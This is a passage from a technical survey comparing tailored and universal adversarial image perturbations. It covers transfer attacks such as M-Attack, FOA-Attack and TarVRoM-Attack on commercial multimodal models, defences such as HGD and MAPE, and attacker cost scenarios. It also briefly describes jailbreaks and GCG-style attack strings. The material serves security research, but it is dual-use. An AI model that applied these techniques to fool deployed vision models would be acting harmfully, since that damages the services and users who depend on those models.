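| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

The threshold can change which attack scores higher. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack leads M-Attack 21.1% to 19.4% at a threshold of 0.3, but M-Attack leads 5.5% to 4.6% at 0.5.

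Li and colleagues also label each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and have GPT-4o check which of them match the victim model's description. In a test with 100 photographs, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 95% of the time by the similarity score. By keywords, 82% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the list, 54% matched at least half, and 13% matched all of it. The "over 90%" in the paper's full title therefore refers to a loose standard. Accidental matches still seem rare, since an older attack, AttackVLM, scored no more than 2% with the same judge and threshold.

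Another error is to count any change in the answer as a success. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured separately whether an attack changed the answer and whether the answer contained the attacker's target phrase, such as a web address. The study compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models. The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, but only 50 answers, or 0.76%, contained any trace of the target, and two contained it word for word. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs and its answers never changed, so the other three models' answers changed almost every time.

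These low rates apply to one combination of attacks. Liu and Lao first optimised an image to carry the phrase, then passed it through AnyAttack's generator, which they found partly erased the phrase. The "human labeller" they describe using to check their automated judge was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Commercial models up to 2026

At the 0.3 threshold, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of photographs with GPT-4.5, 94% with o1 and 78% with Gemini 2.0, but only 29% with Claude 3.5 and 37% with Claude 3.7. o1's long reasoning before it answers didn't protect it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after an image encoder much like other models' has processed the picture.

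In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,000 pairs of pictures with a threshold of 0.5. Their attack, IAU-FOA, extends FOA-Attack by changing the picture's brightness and colour balance during the search and putting less weight on patches that have no good match in the target.

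| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 82.2% |

In August 2026 they also tested IAU-FOA on GPT-5.6 Sol (61.4%), Claude Opus 5 (75.6%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%). The changes to brightness and colour contributed most to the success rate, which fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without them in a smaller test on six commercial models. As with S4ST on classifiers, the attack transfers better when the attacker varies the picture in ways that many encoders tolerate.

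Claude models were the hardest of these victims to attack in 2025 but no longer are. At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack's success rate rose from 5.5% on Claude 3.5 to 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8, but fell from 61.4% on GPT-4o to 28.5% on GPT-5.5. Jia, Qin and colleagues used two more surrogates than Li and colleagues, which may explain part of the rise but not the fall. Newer models are therefore not reliably safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

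*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with O-Attack, which matches features from several late layers of the surrogates instead of only the last. O-Attack averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack with the same three surrogates. More reasoning effort did not reliably defend against the attack and sometimes strengthened it.

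The best tailored attacks can usually make a current model describe the target's main subject, but they seldom make it give nearly the same description as it would for the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results at a threshold of 0.9, where its attack succeeded on 3.3% of pictures with GPT-5.2, 3.8% with GPT-5.4 and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6.

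### One perturbation for any photograph

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, study universal perturbations that aim at a chosen picture. For a target picture x_target, they define the goal as the single δ within the budget that minimises

mean over photographs x and victims f of D( f(x + δ), f(x_target) )

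Here D measures how much the victim model's answer for the perturbed image differs from its answer for the target image. The search instead compares features from open image encoders, and it produces a universal perturbation with a single target.

TarVRoM-Attack addresses gradients that vary widely between rounds of the search, a problem that is milder in tailored attacks. In each round, M-Attack and FOA-Attack randomly choose a crop of the photograph and a crop of the target. A universal attack also chooses the photograph at random, and the gradient then varies so much that the search can fail to improve.

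To make the gradient steadier, the attacker compares each photograph with several crops of the target, one of which always covers the area where the surrogate model's attention is strongest. Lu and colleagues prove that averaging over m independent random crops divides the variance of the gradient by m. The proof covers only the variation that comes from cropping the target, and their printed algorithm takes a separate step for each crop instead of averaging. The proof therefore supports using several crops but doesn't establish how much they improve the attack.

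The attacker also gives more weight to patches of the photograph that already resemble part of the target, because a universal perturbation can't rely on details found in only one photograph.

The last addition is a starting point, δ₀, learned across many targets:

1. The attacker draws a batch of target pictures and, for each one, runs a short search that starts from the current δ₀.
2. The attacker averages the resulting perturbations.
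3. The attacker moves δ₀ part of the way towards that average and repeats the process with new targets.

If the searches for three targets change a pixel value by +8, +6 and −2, the average is +4, so δ₀ moves towards +4 at that pixel. Changes that help with most targets build up, and changes specific to one target tend to cancel out. Perhaps δ₀ mainly suppresses the photograph's own content, which would help with any target.

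A 50-step search starting from δ₀ succeeded on 54.7% of new photographs with GPT-4o, compared with 52.0% for a 300-step search starting from zero. On Gemini 2.0, both searches succeeded on 49.0%. These step counts exclude the computation needed to learn δ₀, so the method saves time only for an attacker with many targets. In the printed algorithm, the targets used to learn δ₀ come from the same pool as those attacked later, although Lu and colleagues report that δ₀ also works well for new targets.

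### Success on seen and unseen photographs

For each target, Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on 20 photographs and tested them on those 20 and on 30 new ones, with a similarity threshold of 0.3. The universal version of FOA-Attack is their own adaptation, and UnivIntruder is the CLIP-based attack from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. They don't say which version of Claude the table refers to, but it is probably Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they cite.

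| Attack | GPT-4o: seen | GPT-4o: unseen | Gemini 2.0: seen | Gemini 2.0: unseen | Claude: seen | Claude: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (tailored) | 91.2% | 3.4% | 80.3% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack (tailored) | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack, universal version | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| UnivIntruder (universal) | 15.0% | 17.9% | 15.0% | 21.1% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
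| AnyAttack (generator) | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| TarVRoM-Attack (universal) | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

For the two tailored attacks, the "unseen" figures measure how well perturbations work on photographs they weren't made for. These perturbations don't carry over, but an attacker who reran the search for each new photograph could expect rates closer to those in the "seen" column.

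The two versions of FOA-Attack give the clearest measure of how much success falls when photographs share a perturbation. On GPT-4o, it falls from 93.0% to 66.7% when 20 photographs share one perturbation, and to 38.0% when that perturbation is applied to new photographs. TarVRoM-Attack recovers 23.7 percentage points of this loss on unseen photographs, and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. If its parts are added in order, 13.0 of the 23.7 points come from using several crops of the target, 1.0 from weighting the patches and 9.7 from the learned starting point. Weighting the patches adds 8.3 points when it is the only change, so its benefit seems to overlap with that of the crops.

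On Claude, TarVRoM-Attack beats both tailored attacks on seen photographs. On the surrogate models, a complete search for tailored perturbations would do at least as well as any universal perturbation, so the advantage must come from better transfer or from limits of the tailored searches. TarVRoM-Attack also differs from the tailored attacks in several ways, so sharing one perturbation across photographs may not be the cause.

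TarVRoM-Attack succeeded more often on unseen photographs when its search used more photographs. With two photographs per target, it succeeded on 95.0% of seen photographs and 9.0% of unseen ones on GPT-4o. With ten, the rates were 87.0% and 42.3%. The rate on unseen photographs was still rising steeply at 20, so a larger set might reduce the remaining gap between seen and unseen photographs.

### Generators, text targets and several images

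Jia, Gao and colleagues describe AnyAttack as a noise generator trained on LAION-400M, a very large collection of images. Its network takes the CLIP features of the target image and outputs a pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph. Because the network doesn't take the photograph as input, every photograph receives the same pattern for a given target, but one network can produce patterns for any number of targets. AnyAttack is therefore a multi-target generator of universal perturbations, a combination not found among the classifier attacks in the earlier sections.

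Lu and colleagues classify AnyAttack as instance-specific, but their results fit the instance-agnostic category better, because AnyAttack's success rates on seen and unseen photographs are almost identical.

It is less clear how well AnyAttack works. Li and colleagues report a 41.9% success rate on GPT-4o, while Lu and colleagues report about 6% at the same threshold. The judge probably doesn't explain the difference, because M-Attack gets similar scores in both papers. The two teams may have used different versions of the trained network. On the 2026 models in Jia, Qin and colleagues' main test, AnyAttack succeeded less than 1% of the time at the stricter threshold of 0.5.

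X-Transfer is also a universal attack, but Lu and colleagues note that its targets are limited to ten fixed text descriptions. Targeting all ten requires more than one pattern.

*LAMP*, by Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), covers the case where a model receives several pictures at once and the attacker controls only some of them, such as the advertisements on a web page. The attacker learns a small, fixed set of universal perturbations, usually two. Part of the loss makes the model's processing of the clean pictures depend more on the perturbed ones, so the disruption spreads.

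On seven open models, including the surrogate, LAMP caused wrong answers in 75.8% of cases on average with a perturbation budget of 12/255, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. LAMP is untargeted, so these rates aren't comparable with those of TarVRoM-Attack. The effect of the spreading term is uncertain, because Ishmam and colleagues report that it adds about 3 percentage points in one test and 12 in another on the same benchmark.

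| Attack | What one perturbation serves | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, FOA-Attack | One photograph | Any picture, with a new search for each photograph and target |
| TarVRoM-Attack | Any photograph | Any picture, with a new search for each target |
| X-Transfer | Any photograph | Ten fixed text descriptions |
| AnyAttack | Any photograph | Any picture, with one run of the network for each target |
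| LAMP | Any photograph in a set of several | None (untargeted) |

### Universal across questions

A multimodal model also receives a question, so an attack can be universal in a way that has no counterpart on classifiers. Liu and Lao describe an attack by Rahmatullaev and colleagues that optimises one image to produce a chosen phrase whatever the user asks. In each step, the attacker draws one of 60 ordinary questions, so the search minimises

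mean over questions q of L(f(x, q), phrase)

This objective has the same form as the one for a universal perturbation, but it averages over questions instead of photographs. The attack is therefore universal across questions but specific to one image.

Authors don't always say which kind of attack they mean. Ishmam and colleagues point out that the Jailbreak-MLLM attack is called "universal" because each perturbed image draws many different harmful answers from a model. The attacker still optimises every image separately, so the attack is instance-specific by the definitions used here.

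Most of the success rates on commercial models were measured using one fixed request. Jia, Qin and colleagues, for example, always asked for a description of the image in no more than 25 words. A perturbation that works for this request might fail when a user asks about one detail. Nie and colleagues show one perturbed image that led six commercial models to answer according to the target, both when describing the image and when answering a question about the scene. Tailored perturbations can therefore carry over between questions and models, but we can't tell from one example how often they do.

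### Strings added to text

An attacker can also add a string of text to a prompt. A string fitted to one prompt corresponds to a tailored perturbation, and one fitted to many prompts to a universal perturbation. As with images, using one string for many prompts can't raise the best possible success on the model used for the search, but the attacker doesn't need a new search for each prompt. Liu and Lao describe GCG, an attack of this kind by Zou and colleagues, as the textual counterpart of universal attacks on images.

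A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. AI developers testing their safeguards generally use "universal jailbreak" to mean one technique that works on many forbidden requests. The term is broader than "universal perturbation" because the technique need not be a fixed string or come from a gradient search.

The distinction between one target and many is also harder to apply to jailbreaks. The attacker always wants the model to comply, but the text that counts as compliance changes with the request. A universal jailbreak therefore has one target if the target is compliance, and many if it is the exact output. Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on which requests testers try. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, has 100 harmful behaviours, and a technique that works on most of them might still fail on a kind of request the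 benchmark omits.

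## Which kind of attack is the greater practical threat?

The practical threat depends on what the attacker can see and prepare, how many images are involved, and how the victim model is defended. A high success rate doesn't help an attacker who can't see the image before it reaches the model, and a generator's ability to work in milliseconds matters little if there is only one image to attack.

### What each attack demands

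| Attack | Before the attack | Once the image arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | A surrogate | The image, and 10 to several hundred rounds on the surrogate |
| Universal perturbation | A surrogate, a set of photographs and one search | One addition, which the attacker can make without seeing the image |
| Generator | A surrogate, a large set of photographs and a training run | The image, and one run of the generator |
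| Printed patch | The same as a universal perturbation, and a printer | Nothing, if the patch is already in view |

Images for training a generator are easy to find. Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP on three collections, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and measured its average success rate against three victim models. The rate was 78% after training on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, 69% with 82,000 everyday scenes from MS-COCO, and 62% with 50,000 pages of comics. Training on random noise failed even against the surrogate. An attacker without the victim's training data therefore succeeds less often but can still attack, as long as the surrogate has learned the same classes.

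Instance-specific attacks take less skill than training a generator. Wang and colleagues maintain a public code library for transfer attacks, so an attacker needs little more than a pretrained network and a script. Training a generator is more error-prone, because a poor choice of network can ruin the attack.

If people will also look at the picture, the attacker may need a smaller perturbation budget, which lowers success for both kinds of attack. When Yang and colleagues cut the budget from 16 to 8, C-GSP's success rate fell from 61.9% to 36.1% on VGG-16 and from 49.6% to 16.3% on ResNet-152. The Logit attack's rate fell from 4.4% to 2.1% on VGG-16 and from 1.2% to 0.8% on ResNet-152.

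### When does a generator pay for itself?

A tailored attack's computing time is the number of rounds times the time for one forward and backward pass through the surrogate. In Yang and colleagues' timings on Inception-v3, each round takes about 13 milliseconds, so the generator's single run, at about 15 milliseconds, takes only slightly longer than one round.

The generator's training time has to be recovered from these savings. If training takes T seconds, the generator breaks even after

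N = T / (time per image for the tailored attack − time per image for the generator)

Yang and colleagues give no training time, so this estimate assumes one day on one GPU, or 86,400 seconds. Compared with the Logit attack, a generator saves enough time to make up for its training after N = 86,400 / (3.900 − 0.015), or about 22,240 images. Eight single-target generators would take eight days to train, so an attacker who needs all eight would have to attack about 178,000 images across the eight classes to make up that time.

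A faster tailored attack greatly shifts the break-even point. The last row of the table extrapolates to 900 rounds, the number that the tailored attack S4ST uses, at the same 13 milliseconds per round.

| Tailored attack | Time per image | Break-even, one generator | Break-even, eight generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, 10 rounds | 0.13 s | 751,000 images | 6.0 million |
| DIM, 20 rounds | 0.26 s | 353,000 | 2.8 million |
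| Logit, 300 rounds | 3.9 s | 22,240 | 178,000 |
| 900 rounds | 11.7 s | 7,400 | 59,000 |

The one-day assumption is plausible. Each training image needs a forward and backward pass through both networks. If the generator's backward pass takes twice as long as its forward pass, the total is about 58 milliseconds per image, or about 19 hours for one epoch of ImageNet. Batching would shorten this, and more epochs would lengthen it. The break-even point is proportional to training time, so a two-day run would double every figure in the last two columns.

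A multi-target generator saves the most computation when the attacker wants many target classes. On the same assumption, the 20 C-GSP generators that cover all of ImageNet's classes would save as much computation as their training took after about 445,000 images. With a separate generator for each of the 1,000 classes, this would take 22 million images.

These figures count attacked images, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the attacker doesn't mind which photographs work, the time per success matters more. When attacks made on Inception-v3 are transferred to six undefended victims, the Logit attack takes about 123 seconds per success, MIM 27 and DIM 11, because the shorter attacks waste less time on failures. C-GSP takes 0.03 seconds, so the time it saves exceeds one day of training after about 700 successes compared with the Logit attack and about 7,800 compared with DIM. Inception-v3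 is an unusually good surrogate for the generator, though. With ResNet-50, the best tailored attacks transfer at least as well as generators, so counting successes wouldn't favour the generator in this way.

### Why robustness to tailored attacks covers shared ones

If a classifier labels a photograph correctly under every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, no universal perturbation or generator output within that budget can fool it on that photograph. If this is true of 40% of photographs, no shared attack within the budget can succeed on more than the other 60%.

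Passing a test with universal perturbations doesn't show that a network resists tailored ones. In the earlier four-pixel example, a defender who tested only universal perturbations would measure a worst-case attack success rate of 50%, while a tailored attacker would succeed on both images. The gap can be much wider on real networks. Mummadi and colleagues' undefended street-scene network would pass a test with targeted universal perturbations at a budget of 15, yet tailored ones fooled it at about 3.

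Both kinds of robustness hold only within the perturbation budget. The pixels of a printed patch can take any value, so a classifier that withstands every perturbation of up to 16 steps per pixel may still fail when a patch appears.

Defenders can train a classifier for either kind of robustness:

tailored: minimise over weights w the mean over x of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]
universal: minimise over weights w the max over δ of [ mean over x of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

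Here f has weights w, and y is the photograph's true class. The first version, ordinary adversarial training, needs a new search for every photograph in every training step. With a 10-round search, training takes roughly 11 times as much computing as usual. In the universal adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, the defender keeps a single δ and updates it once per batch, which only about doubles the computing. They also describe a version that updates δ and the weights from the same gradient with almost no extra computing, and they used it to train on ImageNet.

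Making a model robust to tailored attacks can also lower its accuracy on clean pictures. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-34 on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet whose pictures they reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The network classified 76.4% of clean pictures correctly after normal training and 58.4% after adversarial training.

Mummadi and colleagues designed shared adversarial training to soften this trade-off. The defender divides each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. Groups of one give ordinary adversarial training, and a single group for the whole batch approximates training against universal perturbations. As groups grow, the perturbations used in training get weaker, so the network loses less accuracy learning to withstand them. Mummadi and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training protects better against universal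 perturbations than against tailored ones. A universal perturbation could fool their hardened street-scene network only if it was strong enough for a person to see clearly.

A defender who prepares only for instance-agnostic attacks can use less computation and lose less accuracy, but the attacker can still choose an instance-specific attack, which requires only a surrogate model and a few seconds.

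### Is a reused perturbation easier to detect and block?

In principle, a defender can recover a universal perturbation by averaging many attacked photographs. Suppose that the value of a given pixel varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 64, and that the defender knows its usual average. The average over 1,024 attacked photographs has a standard error of 64 / √1,024 = 2, so a perturbation that shifts the pixel by 10 would stand out by five standard errors. The defender could then subtract the recovered pattern from later uploads, or reject pictures that correlate with it. A defender who has the original of even one attacked photograph can recover the pattern without averaging, by subtracting the original from the attacked version.

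This works only if the defender can collect attacked pictures and the pattern always appears in the same position. An attacker can shift the pattern between uploads or switch to another one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found quite different universal perturbations just by shuffling the training photographs, so blocking one leaves many others.

A generator's outputs vary with the photograph, and averaging them recovers only what they have in common. They could still have a lot in common if the target class is fixed, since all of them contain features of that class. A defender could also train a detector on outputs from published generators, but an attacker might evade it by training a new generator. A defender has the least to compare when the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each photograph.

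Reusing the same perturbation is therefore a weakness, especially against a platform that receives thousands of attacked pictures, but it matters little if the attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Results on defended models

Papers report very different success rates against "robust" models, largely because "robust" can refer to different kinds of training. Chen and colleagues tested six such models. Two were trained on adversarial examples, and the other four are ResNet-50 networks trained on pictures restyled with the textures of paintings or on heavily augmented pictures. The earlier averages of about 62% for Dual-Flow and 29% for CGNC combine both groups.

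The table separates them.

| Surrogate | Attack | Two adversarially trained victims | Four stylised or augmented victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Dual-Flow | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| Inception-v3 | CGNC | 23.5% | 31.2% |
| Inception-v3 | C-GSP | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| Inception-v3 | Logit (tailored) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-152 | Dual-Flow | 49.3% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-152 | CGNC | 24.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-152 | C-GSP | 15.3% | 46.4% |
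| ResNet-152 | Logit (tailored) | 1.2% | 7.4% |

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow did slightly better on the four ResNet-50 victims than on the undefended victims, where it averaged 70.8%. The related architecture probably helps. Training on stylised or augmented pictures is mainly meant to help a network cope with unusual images, and offers limited protection against an attacker who searches for a weakness.

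The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures is an exception. When the attacks were made using Inception-v3, CGNC succeeded against this network on 8.9% of images, compared with 45.9% for Dual-Flow. Textures are unreliable in stylised pictures, so the network has to depend more on shape. According to Chen and colleagues, CGNC's perturbations consist mostly of small, repeated patterns, while Dual-Flow's look more like a complete object. A network that depends less on texture should resist CGNC's perturbations better.

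Simple processing of the input also helps. When Chen and colleagues applied Gaussian smoothing, which blurs fine detail, Dual-Flow's success rate in transferring from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 fell from 82.6% to 53.0%, and CGNC's fell from 63.0% to 28.3%.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses stronger defences. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes the most common label. DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, while NRP and HGD use trained networks to clean the picture before classification. The table gives targeted success rates, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

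| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure | NRP | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T (tailored) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 86.8% |
| Everywhere (tailored) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 56.3% |
| CFM (tailored) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 54.2% |
| M3D (generator) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 80.2% |
| TTP (generator) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 57.8% |
| OPS (tailored) | 45.2% | 36.3% | 39.1% | 48.8% | 70.0% |

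Apart from OPS, tailored and shared attacks fail about equally against the first four defences, and both often defeat HGD. In this test, the choice of defence affects the success rate far more than the kind of attack does.

OPS changes both the picture and the surrogate at random during the search. Its scores on the defended models are suspicious because they are about twice its average of 23.7% on the seven undefended victims other than the surrogate. They look like untargeted rates. For example, TIM, an older untargeted attack, caused errors on 41.7% of images with adversarial training, 32.5% with randomised smoothing and 32.3% with DiffPure. The only success-rate formula that Wang and colleagues print counts every misclassification. They also write that all the attacks in the table have limited effect on defences, which doesn't fit the OPS row. Someone may have scored OPS by the wrong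 rule on the defended models. Rerunning it and counting only the target class would show whether this happened.

### Why the defences differ in strength

HGD learns to remove the kinds of perturbation it was trained on. If a new attack produces a different pattern, the denoiser may leave much of it in place and pass it to an ordinary classifier. L2T succeeds more often against HGD than against five of the seven undefended models.

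Adversarial training makes the classifier's output less sensitive to small changes of any kind. To produce a chosen class, a perturbation may then have to add features that the network still recognises at low contrast, which is difficult when each pixel can change by at most 16 steps. Randomised smoothing and DiffPure weaken a perturbation with random noise. The attacker can't know the exact noise in advance, and it destroys patterns that depend on precise pixel values.

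The two adversarially trained models that Chen and colleagues attacked are less robust than the one in the benchmark, probably because their training used easier perturbations. One of them was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks computed on other networks. A generator with a budget of 16 can produce patterns quite unlike those of one-step attacks.

Universal perturbations can also defeat such networks if the attacker designs them to. Yang and colleagues measured how much untargeted attacks raised the error rates of three ensemble-trained networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the original universal perturbation raised error rates by 1 to 2 percentage points. RHP, a later attack that learns universal perturbations against defended models, raised them by 25 to 33 points, and by 57 to 61 points with a budget of 32.

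Attackers who only want an error also do better against the strong defences. Wang and colleagues report that even the basic I-FGSM attack has a success rate of 39.7% against adversarial training. Few attacks score lower, so the network probably misclassifies most of these images without any attack. Two generators, CD-AP and the one by Nakka and Salzmann, score barely higher, at 42.1% and 41.1%. The tailored attack L2T reaches 48.6%, and DRA, which first retrains the surrogate, reaches 70.8%. DRA also causes errors on 85.7% of images with randomised smoothing and 75.3% with DiffPure. An untargeted tailored attack is therefore the most serious of the attacks in this benchmark against a well-defended model.

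### MAPE and defences that remove perturbations

MAPE, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to make denoising work against unfamiliar surrogates. A separate network E estimates the perturbation in a picture x, and the classifier receives x − E(x). To train E, the defender follows four steps:

1. The defender picks one of ten pretrained classifiers and computes adversarial examples on it.
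2. The network E processes a mixture of these and clean pictures, and the classifier labels the results.
3. The defender updates E to make the labels correct, leaving the classifier unchanged.
4. For the next batch, the defender picks another classifier at random, favouring those whose outputs differ most from the last one's and those used least so far.

The last step addresses HGD's weakness. When Liu and colleagues trained E on a single classifier, accuracy under attack on Mini-ImageNet fell by 7.2 percentage points if the attacker used a different surrogate. With MAPE, it fell by only 1.7 points.

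They then tested untargeted attacks with a budget of 8 against a ResNet-34. Under the strongest attack from ShuffleNet, a network not used in training, the undefended ResNet-34 classified 0.4% of Mini-ImageNet pictures correctly. With MAPE, its accuracy was 69.9%, not far below its 74.9% on clean pictures. Its accuracy was 64.4% with HGD and 55.6% with adversarial training.

MAPE restored accuracy to only 64.3–65.9% against attacks made on a vision transformer, even though these attacks were weaker, leaving the undefended victim 26.8–42.5% accurate. All ten of MAPE's training classifiers were convolutional, so its training included no perturbations made on a transformer.

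The attacks in these tests are all tailored and untargeted, and the attacker doesn't know about the defence. A universal perturbation or a generator's output contains stronger features of its own. E might recognise these easily or mistake them for part of the picture. MAPE's training also used budgets between 4 and 12, less than the 16 in most targeted experiments. Its accuracy against tailored attacks is encouraging, but we can't assume it would be as accurate against shared ones.

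### What real attackers do

Laboratory experiments measure what an attacker could do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. It asks researchers to state what an attack would cost and why an attacker would choose it over something easier.

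The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), covers both instance-specific and instance-agnostic attacks, including optimisation-based attacks on single inputs, universal perturbations and physical attacks. Listing an attack in a taxonomy establishes that it is possible and worth naming, but isn't evidence of how often anyone uses it.

Recent tests on commercial services are closer to practice. In 2026, tailored perturbations made several of the latest multimodal models describe the wrong picture in more than 60% of cases. However, the attackers were researchers who chose both the pictures and the question. These tests are good evidence that deployed models are vulnerable, but not that criminals exploit them this way.

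Apruzzese and colleagues' argument counts against both kinds of attack, since both use gradients at some stage. It may count slightly less against shared attacks, because one skilled person could train a generator or a universal perturbation that others could apply without computing any gradients. But published code has made tailored attacks easy to run too. An attacker who can crop the picture or cover part of it may not bother with either kind.

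### Four situations

When the attacker uploads a single photograph, an instance-specific attack is the greater threat. The attacker has the picture and can spend minutes or hours on it, so the four seconds that an instance-agnostic attack would save don't matter. The attacker can also compute several perturbations, test them on other models, and upload the one that fools the most models. Choosing a target class takes no extra work. The main obstacles are the platform's processing, such as resizing and compression, and any defence it uses. If the victim model is well defended, the attacker may have to settle for an untargeted error.

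An attacker altering a live camera feed at 30 frames per second has about 33 milliseconds per frame. A C-GSP generator can produce a perturbation in that time on hardware like that used by Yang and colleagues. MIM would miss about four frames while computing one perturbation, and the Logit attack about 117. A universal perturbation only has to be added to each frame. Shared attacks therefore have the advantage if the scene changes quickly. With a fixed camera and a nearly still scene, an attacker could compute a perturbation for one frame and reuse it on the next few, which makes the distinction between tailored and shared attacks less clear.

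To alter the frames, though, the attacker needs access to the connection between the camera and the classifier, and could use that access to replace the frames entirely. A faint perturbation is useful mainly if a person is watching the same feed and would notice a replacement.

An attacker who can't alter the digital image has to put something in front of the camera. That favours an instance-agnostic attack such as Brown and colleagues' printed "toaster" patch, which doesn't depend on a particular background. But people may notice the patch and remove it.

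Faint perturbations can survive printing too. Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial examples with a phone, and the network still misclassified a large share of them. One-step perturbations survived better than iterative ones, probably because printing and photographing destroy the finer adjustments that an iterative search makes. More iterations can therefore weaken a physical attack, even when they strengthen the digital version.

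An attack designed for physical use, such as RFCoA, may still transfer poorly between models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RFCoA succeeded on more than 98% of images against three convolutional networks, which were probably its surrogates. Its success rate was only 5.9% against MobileNet-v2 and 0.7% against a vision transformer.

For a million images, the Logit attack takes about 45 GPU-days on Inception-v3. A generator takes about four hours, plus the assumed day of training. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the Logit attack costs about $2,170 and the generator about $56. A cost of $2,170 wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who could also rent 45 GPUs and finish in a day. MIM would need only a day and a half on one GPU, but it transfers very poorly.

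The savings from shared attacks matter more if the attacker has little money, wants results immediately, or has to attack many millions of pictures. With many target classes, a multi-target generator is the natural choice, since training separately for each class would use up much of the savings. However, the platform would also see many of the attacker's altered pictures. A universal perturbation would then be the easiest to recover and block, and a generator whose output varies with each photograph would probably last longer.
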